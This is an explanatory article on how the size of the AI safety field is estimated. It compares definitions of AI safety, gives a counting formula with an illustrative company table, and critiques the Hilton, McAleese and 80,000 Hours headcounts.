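# What Counts as AI Safety Work When Sizing the Field

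## What it means to count the AI safety field

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Estimates of its size vary widely, in large part because they count different things. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time staff. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted 20,690 authors across AI safety and AI ethics research. A count that also included content moderators and academics working on robustness would be larger still.

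The main disagreement is over which harms AI safety work has to address. On a narrow definition, AI safety is work to prevent catastrophic or existential harm from highly capable AI systems, where "existential" means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On a broad definition, it is work to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, including bias, privacy loss and unreliable behavior. Someone who tests whether a chatbot could help a terrorist build a weapon counts under both definitions, while someone who checks whether a hiring program turns down too many women counts only under the broad one.

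Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as its makers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behavior, goals and values. A model that flatters its users because human raters rewarded flattery during training is a small, everyday failure of alignment. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, for example by examining what the parts of its neural network respond to. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists both as branches of technical AI safety, meaning research and engineering on the AI systems themselves. The non-technical side consists of governance, policy, strategy and advocacy. Responsible AI is the usual name in companies, universities and government for work on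 fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. It has its own teams and conferences, and whether it is part of AI safety depends on the definition used.

Even specialists do not share one vocabulary. Casper and Mindermann note in their glossary that other authors use the same terms differently, and that their own definitions apply only to their document. Their scope is also narrower in some ways than a newcomer might expect. They exclude policy research and single-purpose systems such as self-driving cars, so an engineer who works full-time on keeping an autonomous car from hitting pedestrians falls outside it.

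### Who uses the figures

Career advisers use estimates of the field's size to argue that it is neglected. If few people work on a large problem, the next person to join can probably take up something important that would already be taken in a crowded field. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks). Qureshi compares this with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organization. A funder deciding where the next million dollars will do most good can reason the same way, using budgets instead of staff.

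The comparison is rough because a charity's employees include its accountants and receptionists, while the AI figure covers only people who focus their work on the risks. A consistent count would require adding support staff to the AI figure or removing them from the charity's.

80,000 Hours also uses the numbers to argue that deliberate recruitment and training work. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* opens with growth from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, and offers much of that growth as evidence. A high count supports this argument but weakens the argument that the field is neglected, which is one reason to ask how an author arrived at a figure before accepting conclusions drawn from it.

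Journalists use headcounts to check companies' claims about safety against their staffing. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the investment in safety roles a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems. A company could respond by truthfully reporting a much bigger number that included its privacy, fraud and moderation teams.

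Governments also have an interest in the count. Singapore convened the meeting behind Casper and Mindermann's document partly to drive public and private investment in safety research, and it is hard to judge whether investment is keeping pace without knowing roughly where it started. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University, similarly argues that training programs and policy for the wider AI workforce need reliable measures of the supply of workers and employers' demand for them.

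### Unit, inclusion rule and share

Anyone sizing the AI safety field has to decide what to add up, which cases to include, and how much of each mixed case to count.

The first choice is the unit, which can be people, full-time equivalents (FTEs), papers or dollars. One FTE is one person's full working time, so ten professors who each spend a fifth of their working time on alignment count as ten people but two FTEs. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the standard guide to measuring research and development, defines headcount and FTEs separately, and Eurostat (2026), the statistical office of the European Union, publishes figures for research staff in both.

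Writing about AI safety can easily confuse full-time equivalents (FTEs) with people. The 1,100 estimate is a sum of FTEs, but Qureshi restates it as 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. If many of those people work on the problem part time, there are more than 1,100 of them. The restatement also changes the subject, since the original refers to "AI safety" and doesn't name existential risk.

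Authors are an even looser unit. Roytburg and Miller count 20,690 authors across 6,442 papers, and a student who worked on one of those papers and then left the field counts as much as the head of a laboratory. Subtracting 1,100 FTEs from 20,690 authors therefore doesn't give the size of the ethics field.

The inclusion rule is the test, stated or unstated, that decides whether a person, paper or dollar is counted. Such a rule can be very exact, as it is in research statistics. Under the Frascati definitions that Eurostat follows, research personnel include scientists and the managers, technicians, administrators and clerks who serve the research directly, but not canteen, maintenance or security staff. The wages of those excluded staff still count as research expenditure, so a cook at a research institute is correctly included in the spending figure but not in the personnel figure.

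Eurostat also has a second category, human resources in science and technology, which includes anyone who has completed tertiary education or works in a scientific or technical occupation. A chemistry graduate who sells insurance belongs to it. This looser rule produces significantly higher totals than the one for research personnel.

CSET, by contrast, used a narrower definition of the American AI workforce. It argues that earlier measures grouped together people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs, and people whose tasks AI might change. CSET counted only roles that need specialized knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems. It found about 519,000 workers as of March 2026, substantially fewer than previous counts.

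Counts of the AI safety field tend not to spell out their inclusion rules, so readers can interpret them differently. 80,000 Hours thinks the 1,100 figure is probably an undercount because it reads the estimate as covering only organizations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. In the discussion under *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, its author gives a wider rule that includes organizations that focus on or contribute significantly to governance, advocacy, or research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. This rule could include a university group or company team that does relevant work under another name, which the narrower rule would exclude.

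Some estimators use affiliation to identify safety papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gathers them partly from a list of organizations that includes small specialist groups, such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as Google Research and Meta. This method works well for specialist groups, but affiliation is almost no help on its own in picking out the safety papers of a company that publishes on everything from translation to chip design. The count for such a company depends heavily on how the estimator screens its papers further.

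That difficulty leads to the third choice, the share of a mixed organization, job or paper to count. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers and assigned each to exactly one class, so a paper on both safety and ethics could count as only one. Roytburg and Miller allowed fractions by dividing the number of safety keywords a paper matched by its total of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75. On that scale, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were mixed.

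When the field is counted in people, an outsider usually judges what share of their work is AI safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* makes an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs in each organization, based on its team page, LinkedIn and published output. That guess implies a share without stating it. It is hard to see an alternative, because few employers publish how their staff divide their time, and fewer still would divide it by someone else's definition.

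### The count as a formula

These choices fit into one line:

N(D) = Σᵢ hᵢ × sᵢ(D)

The size of the field under a definition D of AI safety is N(D) = Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ(D), summed over organizations. Here hᵢ is the staff of organization i, and sᵢ(D) is the share of their working time, from 0 to 1, that counts as AI safety work under D. If hᵢ is measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so is N(D). An independent researcher can be counted as an organization of one. The same formula works for money if hᵢ is the organization's budget and sᵢ(D) is the share of its spending that counts under D.

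An alignment nonprofit has a share close to 1 under almost any definition, and a shoe factory has a share of 0. An organization the estimator has never heard of also contributes 0, whatever its share, because the estimate leaves it out.

An imaginary AI company has 100 full-time employees. For each group of employees, the table gives the share of time that a narrow and a broad definition might count as safety work, and the resulting FTEs. The numbers are made up for illustration.

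| Group in the invented company | People | Narrow share | Narrow FTEs | Broad share | Broad FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 6 | 100% | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| Engineers who train the model on human ratings | 10 | 20% | 2 | 50% | 5 |
| Engineers who make the product robust | 8 | 0% | 0 | 50% | 4 |
| Fairness and privacy staff | 5 | 0% | 0 | 100% | 5 |
| Content moderators | 12 | 0% | 0 | 100% | 12 |
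| Product, sales, administration and others | 59 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Whole company | 100 | 8% | 8 | 32% | 32 |

The company contributes 100 × 0.08 = 8 FTEs to the narrow total and 100 × 0.32 = 32 to the broad one, though the same people are doing the same jobs in both calculations.

Changing the unit also changes the result. If the estimator counts people instead of FTEs and includes anyone who spends any admissible time, the ten engineers who train the model count in full under the narrow definition. The narrow figure then rises from 8 FTEs to 16 people, and the broad figure from 32 FTEs to 41 people. If the estimator includes only people who give at least half their time, the narrow figure drops to 6 and the broad one stays at 41. An estimator who treats affiliation as sufficient would count all 100.

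The total also depends on whether support staff are counted. If three of the 59 others manage and administer the alignment team full time, a rule modeled on the Frascati Manual would count them. The narrow total would then rise by more than a third, from 8 to 11, even though nobody's work had changed.

### Why careful estimators disagree

Some disagreements come from ordinary errors or gaps. One commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* thought it missed dozens of organizations doing at least some work on AI safety. Its author replied that the search had not found the ones the commenter named and that they would be added. More searching can fill such gaps, and a better staff list can correct a wrong value of h.

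Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Two estimators with complete personnel files for the invented company can both count correctly and still report 8 and 32, because they are answering different questions. Someone who wants to know how much labor goes into preventing a catastrophe has good reason to leave the moderators out, while someone interested in the labor that goes into protecting people from AI products has good reason to include them.

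Agreeing on a definition does not entirely remove the problem, because estimators can still apply it differently. Under the same narrow definition, the 20% entry for the engineers who train the model might be 60% if the estimator thinks the engineers' methods will help to control much more capable systems, or 0% if the estimator sees their work as ordinary product work. Official statistics have a milder version of this problem. Eurostat warns that some countries include external research staff in their headcounts and others do not, although all of them use the same manual.

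The formula also gives some idea of where to look when two totals differ. If two estimators use the same staff figures and the definitions A and B, the gap between them is

N(B) − N(A) = Σᵢ hᵢ × [sᵢ(B) − sᵢ(A)]

This gap depends mainly on large mixed organizations, since specialist organizations have shares near 1 on both sides. In a company of 50,000 people, a change of one percentage point in the admitted share moves the total by 500 FTEs, nearly half of the 1,100 estimate and equal to the staff of ten 50-person specialist nonprofits. Even if an estimator counts every small research group correctly, most of the final figure can still come from a rough guess about a few very large employers.

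## Competing definitions of AI safety

The D in the formula stands for a definition of AI safety, and writers in the field use at least four. The broad and narrow definitions differ over how severe a harm has to be to count. A third depends on whether anyone intended the harm, and a fourth on what methods the researchers use, so these two don't fit on a single scale from narrow to broad.

### Four definitions

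In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) state the broad definition precisely and call it the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The definition applies to research projects, so it doesn't settle whether professional content moderators count.

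One version of the narrow definition, called the Catastrophic Conception, adds that the catastrophe would come from future systems. That restriction is outdated. Casper and Mindermann report that several developers can no longer use their own evaluations to rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Testing a model already on sale can therefore count as work to prevent catastrophe.

Other definitions depend on intent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that shaped the field's early technical agenda, was about unintended and harmful behavior resulting from poor design. For example, a warehouse robot might knock over shelves because its makers rewarded only speed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) keeps this focus, defining AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, including everything from unreliable performance to existential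 threats.

Deliberate misuse is hard to classify when AI safety is defined as preventing unintended harm. If a terrorist gets working instructions for an attack from a chatbot, the user intended the harm but the developer did not. If only the developer's intentions count, almost all misuse is unintended and the definition excludes very little.

Finally, some writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies the hazards of a built system, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this adds nothing if it only means that both fields try to prevent harm. It is a separate definition only if it classifies work by its methods. Measuring how often a medical model fails on unfamiliar scans would then count as AI safety work, but a philosophical argument that intelligent machines would tend to seek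 power would not, even if its author wrote it to prevent human extinction.

### The case for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many AI safety researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but often speak and act as though it were false. In philosophical terms, the researchers' manifest concept, the one they take themselves to be using, differs from their operative concept, the one that determines what they call AI safety. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote it, contains both concepts. It defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

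They find the same focus on catastrophe in research papers and organizations' mission statements. One example is researcher Richard Ngo's introduction to "AGI safety", which is about AI systems that escape human control. They treat "AGI safety" as another name for the whole field, though Ngo could have meant only part of it. Such statements are good evidence of how prominent people describe the field, but weaker evidence of what conferences accept or funders pay for, which matters more for measuring the field's size.

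They also criticize the tendency to treat safety engineering as the whole field, which they see in a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, who hoped that a shared engineering approach would bring ethics and safety researchers together. This definition covers a wide range of harms, but it excludes conceptual work on alignment and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

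The Safety Conception has limits too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much of the work on whether people with power over AI hold it legitimately, because that work isn't naturally about reducing harm. They also exclude research that values transparency for its own sake and research on how AI could enable new forms of political representation. Work on accountability is a borderline case, since its main goal is often justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed. A broad estimate that counted every author at a fairness conference would therefore include some people whom even this definition excludes.

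They choose between the definitions using conceptual engineering, a method that asks what concept it would be best to have. They want a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's typical research programs belong together and helps reduce the harm AI does.

The explanatory argument starts from the variety of work in the field, which ranges from philosophy about why machines might seek power to technical work on anomaly detection, which spots inputs unlike those a system was built to handle. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the aim of preventing harm unites this work. Preventing catastrophe unites it much less well, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as interpretability are useful whatever the size of the harm. Large and small harms can also have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions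 because its training text contained such material. They conclude that any narrower definition would leave out connections like this one, while any wider definition would add unrelated projects.

This argument is more convincing about methods than about aims. A narrow definition based on aims would include a researcher who studies today's chatbots to prevent a later catastrophe, but exclude one who runs the same experiment for the sake of today's users. Whether that exclusion is arbitrary depends on what the category is for.

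In their normative argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and governments choose advisers from its experts on the same basis. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the two restricted communities to prevent less harm because they would automatically pass over useful projects and experts.

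Critics of the Catastrophic Conception also worry about gatekeeping. If two papers report similar experiments on a current model, but only one argues that the results will carry over to more advanced systems, only that one would count as safety research under this conception. The people who write such arguments are mostly those who already accept the conception. Another danger is that companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

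One objection is that a broader field would neglect catastrophic risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. They say it would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, but they suspect it would not prevent more.

The reply assumes that the broader community would rank projects by the harm they prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini build that ranking into their imaginary community, so that community is bound to do well in the comparison. In practice, a definition only determines which projects are eligible. Funders and conferences choose among them for many reasons, including fashion and how easy the results are to measure.

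### The case for separate names

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, said that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI systems lend fairly should have different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risks, similarly recommended that people name their specific concern, so someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

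This objection is hard to answer for anyone who wants to know whether a problem is neglected. Suppose the invented company from the earlier table goes from 12 content moderators to 24. Its broad total rises from 32 to 44 FTEs, while its narrow total stays at 8. A funder who saw only the broad total would think the company's safety work had grown by more than a third and might give elsewhere, even though the company had hired nobody new to work on preventing a catastrophe.

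Albergotti also raises the political worry that opponents of content moderation may turn against work against bioweapons if the two share a label. This is plausible, but the article offers opinions from people in the industry, not evidence that it has happened.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its label, so they would not accept separate names as a compromise. But their reasons concern who publishes together, who gets funding and which experts governments hear. An estimator can accept all of these reasons and still report a separate figure for work on catastrophic harm, as long as the figure's name matches what it includes. A health ministry can likewise count heart surgeons separately without doubting that they belong to medicine.

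### The scope of official documents

Official documents mostly draw the boundary by listing risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that grew out of an intergovernmental summit in 2023, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- **Malicious use:** criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
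- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of human control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labor market and on human autonomy.

This scope is much wider than the narrow definition and includes, for example, an economist who studies AI and unemployment. But it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition covered, so a specialist in algorithmic bias is no longer in scope. Bengio and colleagues say they now focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and want to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel.

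AI companies' frontier safety frameworks are usually narrower. In these documents, a company explains how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and limit those risks. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven list biological or chemical weapons among the threats they cover, and six list AI that automates AI research. Only Cohere's and NVIDIA's list unlawful discrimination. Silva and Oduro note that most frameworks have no threshold that would trigger safeguards if a model performed worse for some racial groups than for others. Under NVIDIA's, however, cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination go to an ethics committee.

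A company's safety framework may not cover everything the company regards as safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and leaves other concerns to the company's usage rules and its research on societal impacts. An estimate that used the policy to decide who counts as safety staff at Anthropic would miss the people who work on those other concerns.

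Companies don't even define "catastrophic" the same way. Anthropic uses the word in its ordinary sense and declines to adopt any legal definition. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and defines "systemic" risks as those that count as catastrophic under California's law or as systemic under the European Union's. An amendment to either law could change what the framework covers.

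Casper and Mindermann include a wide range of harms but limit which methods count. Although they exclude policy research and single-purpose systems, their priorities include keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data and measuring whether chatbots reinforce users' harmful beliefs. Their 2026 edition also makes societal resilience a separate research area, meaning preparation for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. Research on screening orders for synthetic DNA belongs there, even if the researchers never work on an AI model.

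### Who sets the definition

Much of this dispute is about who has the authority to define AI safety. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They noted that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harms from current systems. If their criticism is right, a headcount based on the technical agenda partly reflects the priorities of the companies and governments that fund that agenda.

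The two sides disagree about the term's history. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, says the term "AI safety" was adopted around 2015 in an attempt to make work on existential risk respectable by including problems such as self-driving cars that crash. Researchers later popularized "AI existential safety" to counter the resulting dilution. Nelson told Albergotti nearly the reverse, that the foundational work always used a broad definition and the British institute tried to narrow it in 2023. Both accounts could be partly right, since Nelson was describing the history of research on safe algorithms, while the essay is about the term itself. The older usage isn't necessarily the better one for sizing the field.

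De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analyzed how 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic framed safety. The companies named risks ranging from bias to existential threats. They described safety as a responsibility shared with users and governments, but were vague about who would be accountable for actual harm. They also presented themselves as the natural authorities on safety, citing their expert committees and technical knowledge. Google argued that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the vast majority of cases, though it conceded that leaving some especially transformative uses to companies alone would be undemocratic.

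De and colleagues found broad definitions of safety partly because they searched for words such as "trust", "transparency" and "accountability" as well as "safety". They also did not test whether the documents changed anyone else's definition. Even so, the same three companies describe safety broadly to the public and much more narrowly in their frontier frameworks, where they set thresholds for action.

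### Five projects under four definitions

The table below applies the four definitions to five sample projects, each assumed to aim at reducing harm.

A hiring-bias audit checks whether a program treats some groups of applicants unfairly. It counts as engineering because it looks for cases where using the system leads to unwanted outcomes. Silva and Oduro's one-class scheme would put the audit under ethics instead, and the self-driving car under reliability.

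A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. Defenses against jailbreaks are a disputed case under the third definition because the model's behavior is unintended but the attacker acts deliberately. Whether such a defense helps prevent a catastrophe depends on what the model would otherwise reveal.

An uplift test measures how much more a would-be attacker can do with a model than without it. The attacker intends the harm, and the model may be working as designed.

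Compute governance means rules about the chips and data centers that developers use to build AI. A paper proposing such rules is policy work, not machine-learning research or engineering, so Casper and Mindermann would leave it out. They would include technical work on chips that let a company prove it is keeping its commitments.

| Project | Any harm | Catastrophe | Unintended behavior | Safety engineering |
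|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-bias audit | Yes | No | Yes, unless the bias is deliberate | Yes |
| Jailbreak defense | Yes | Depends on what it blocks | Disputed | Yes |
| Bioweapons-uplift test | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| Self-driving car's reliability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compute-governance paper | Yes | Yes, if catastrophe is its concern | No | No |

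## Counting people organization by organization

The usual way to estimate how many people work on AI safety is to list the organizations, guess how many staff at each do safety work, and add up the guesses. This applies the earlier formula by hand, but estimators normally record only the product for each organization. Readers therefore can't tell how much of a low figure is due to a small staff and how much to a small share of staff doing safety work. The two best-known estimates, by Benjamin Hilton and Stephen McAleese, both rely heavily on this method.

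### Hilton's estimate of 400

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, estimated about 400 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. The 400 excludes complementary roles, such as support staff, which Hilton estimated much more roughly at about 800.

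Hilton's inclusion rule is explicit and narrow. He left out people who were still building the skills for a job in the field, such as students taking machine-learning courses in order to do alignment research later, and engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but weren't designed mainly for it. He also counted only time spent directly on existential risk. Hilton thought that much other work on AI safety and ethics was relevant to existential risk, but he classed it as indirect. He also excluded efforts to prevent wars between great powers as indirect, even though a more peaceful world might handle AI better.

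Hilton then estimated the total in three ways. First, he estimated each organization's FTEs from the staff and researchers listed in AI Watch, a database of people and organizations in the field. Second, he adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science, and added an allowance for academics in other disciplines. Third, he took the figures McAleese published in 2022 and sorted the organizations slightly differently. The table gives the mean from each method, with its 90% interval in parentheses.

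| Method | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs | Sum of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 |
| McAleese's 2022 estimate, adapted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 |

To combine them, Hilton used the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

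Technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

Governance and strategy: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, or about 400, and the technical part is 74% of it.

A geometric mean makes sense when estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because an estimate of double the true number cancels out one of half the true number. It also gives less weight to a single high figure. Ordinary averages would have produced 348 and 111, for a total of 458. But the choice of methods matters more than the choice of average. The total falls to about 340 without the Leech-based method and is 680 with that method alone. Most of the gap comes from the technical side, where the Leech-based figure includes an explicit allowance for academics.

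The first and third methods give almost the same total, 347 and 348, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The first counts nearly twice as many people in governance as the third. Both also rely on lists of organizations, so both could easily miss a little-known group. Hilton warned that AI Watch might lack some organizations, count some people twice, or include people who had left. One reader of McAleese's 2022 estimate thought the database was missing several well-known groups, including the Alignment Research Center.

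Hilton meant his interval of 200 to 1,000 people to cover uncertainty about whom to count as well as uncertainty in his data. He asked whether it would be truthful, across a range of plausible definitions, to say that this many people work directly on existential risk. This is a sensible way to handle a vague boundary, but all of those definitions are limited to existential risk. Under a broader definition that includes fairness and privacy work, the total could be far above 1,000.

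The estimate took about two days and replaced a figure of 300 that had taken three or four hours. Hilton attributed the difference to better estimation, not to a notable change in the number of researchers. A chart with 300 for 2022 and 400 for 2023 would show growth of a third that probably didn't happen. Hilton didn't think more work on the estimate was worthwhile, because the field would look highly neglected at either figure. That is reasonable for a career adviser, but measuring growth requires more precision than he was aiming for.

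### McAleese's estimate of 1,100

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the source of the 1,100 figure, lists 67 active technical organizations with 604 FTEs and 49 non-technical ones with 500, for a total of 1,104. McAleese found the organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites himself and guessed the FTEs. More than half of the technical entries are for groups of five or fewer. The largest entries are 50 FTEs for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and 40 for Anthropic.

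Several readers objected to the figures for the large companies. McAleese had estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 technical safety staff, but one reader thought it had more than 40. Another was surprised that the numbers for both Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so small. McAleese replied that he had looked at the companies' research agendas and publications and had included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. In the formula, this meant setting the share to 1 for the safety teams and 0 for everyone else in the company. He accepted that his figures might be too low, and that a large number of staff who sometimes work on safety could add significantly to the total. His earlier estimate, from 2022, had been too low, and after comments on it he doubled his figures for both DeepMind and OpenAI from 5 to 10.

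Insiders corrected smaller entries in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, said its entry of 10 FTEs should be about 18. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed at 25, said perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very powerful AI and the rest covered wider questions of ethics and the humanities. That would cut the entry to about 6, and McAleese offered to lower it. The first correction fixes a headcount, but the second applies a narrower definition of AI safety work. Under a broad definition, the original 25 might have been about right.

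The technical list also mistakenly included Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research programs, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese promised to remove the duplicate. One copy of the post now gives 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs, while another gives 604 and 500. Both totals round to the headline figure of 1,100.

The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI also named missing Chinese institutes, including one in Beijing with "AI safety" in its web address, and missing American centers for responsible AI, such as one at Carnegie Mellon University. Leaving out the Beijing institute looks like an oversight under almost any rule. The post doesn't include guidelines for what counts, so a reader can't tell whether the Carnegie Mellon center's absence is an oversight or deliberate. The researcher asked McAleese to add guidelines.

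This reader's main objection was that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organizations, while many people do safety work elsewhere, especially in universities. McAleese agreed and described his number as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of someone who is left out of the count because they consider themselves a language-model researcher, though they divide their time between ordinary benchmark testing and new alignment methods.

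McAleese's 2022 estimate included some of these people. He counted about 80 independent researchers, academics and program participants by checking who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The 2025 lists have entries for some professors' groups and a few individuals, but no general category for everyone else.

In other ways the rule became looser. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, explicitly excluded self-driving cars and AI bias, and counted researchers. The 2025 post has no such definition. Its non-technical list includes 20 FTEs at the campaign group Pause AI, 50 at the European Union's AI Office and 5 at an organization that supports whistleblowers. Some of these people may well work on existential risk, but few are researchers. The two editions' totals, 400 and 1,100, therefore do not measure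 the same thing.

McAleese's figures for past years have also gone up. One reader noticed that the 2025 post showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 post had shown fewer than 50. The reader argued that if McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, the current number was probably 50% to 100% higher than his count. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 604.

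McAleese explained that his list was longer, which raised the total for many years at once, and that he had changed how he estimated staff numbers for past years. In 2022 he assumed that each organization began with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he used an organization's current size for every year since its founding, so a group founded by 2015 that had 10 FTEs in 2025 was also counted as having 10 in 2015. Google DeepMind was counted as having 30 FTEs in every year since 2010. When someone who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

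The first explanation supports the reader's suspicion that people are still missing, but the second weakens it, because a change in how McAleese fills in old years doesn't affect how many people he is missing today. That change also makes the field's growth look slower than it was, since it puts too many people in the early years.

### From 400 to "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours has since replaced the 2022 article containing Hilton's estimate with a new guide to power-seeking AI, as Zershaaneh Qureshi told forum readers. In the guide, 80,000 Hours gives a much higher estimate of a few thousand people now working on major AI risks, though not all of them on power-seeking. The guide gives no method for this estimate, and neither does Qureshi's later article with the same figure.

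The guide uses 300 as the figure for 2022, although Hilton had replaced it with 400 in December of that year. The field appears to have grown 3.7-fold if the count rose from 300 to 1,100, but 2.75-fold if it started at 400.

The founding dates in McAleese's lists help show how much of the rise from 400 to 1,100 FTEs is real. About 440 of the 1,100 are at organizations he dates to 2023 or later, including the UK institute, the European AI Office and Goodfire, an interpretability company. That is more than 60% of the increase of 700. Some of these people will have moved from older groups, so 440 is too high as a measure of growth, but older groups were hiring too. The 2025 technical list also has 39 organizations founded in 2022 or earlier, while the 2022 list had 20 in total. Some of the added staff were therefore already in the field, but McAleese had missed them or put them in his general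 category. Growth probably explains more than half of the rise, and better searching and the looser rule explain the rest.

McAleese counted 1,100 in September 2025, and Qureshi published a figure of a few thousand in February 2026. At the growth rates McAleese found, 21% a year for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones, five months would add only about 100. Nearly all of the difference must come from counting more kinds of people, or from a higher guess about how many people McAleese's count left out.

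The change is partly that 80,000 Hours wants to include people outside organizations that call their work AI safety, and partly that it considers a wider range of risks. Qureshi's list of major challenges includes small groups using AI to seize power, the welfare of AI systems themselves, and conflict that could lead to a great-power war. Hilton had excluded work on great-power conflict as indirect. A philosopher who studies whether AI systems can suffer would probably have been outside his count too, but could be among Qureshi's few thousand. Qureshi also refers to people, whereas Hilton estimated FTEs.

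Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader of his newsletter that the organization had commissioned newer but unpublished estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction. Based on his knowledge of the organizations, Todd was fairly confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment. He thought many of the other main risks got less attention.

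This is a useful upper limit from someone who knows the field well, but "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000. Todd's figure also covers only misalignment, while the guide's few thousand covers all the major risks. Both can be right if work on the other risks adds fairly few people.

### A 2026 count of company staff

Olson's March 2026 column has a newer headcount, though only for large AI companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of these people were at OpenAI, and reportedly two or three were at xAI.

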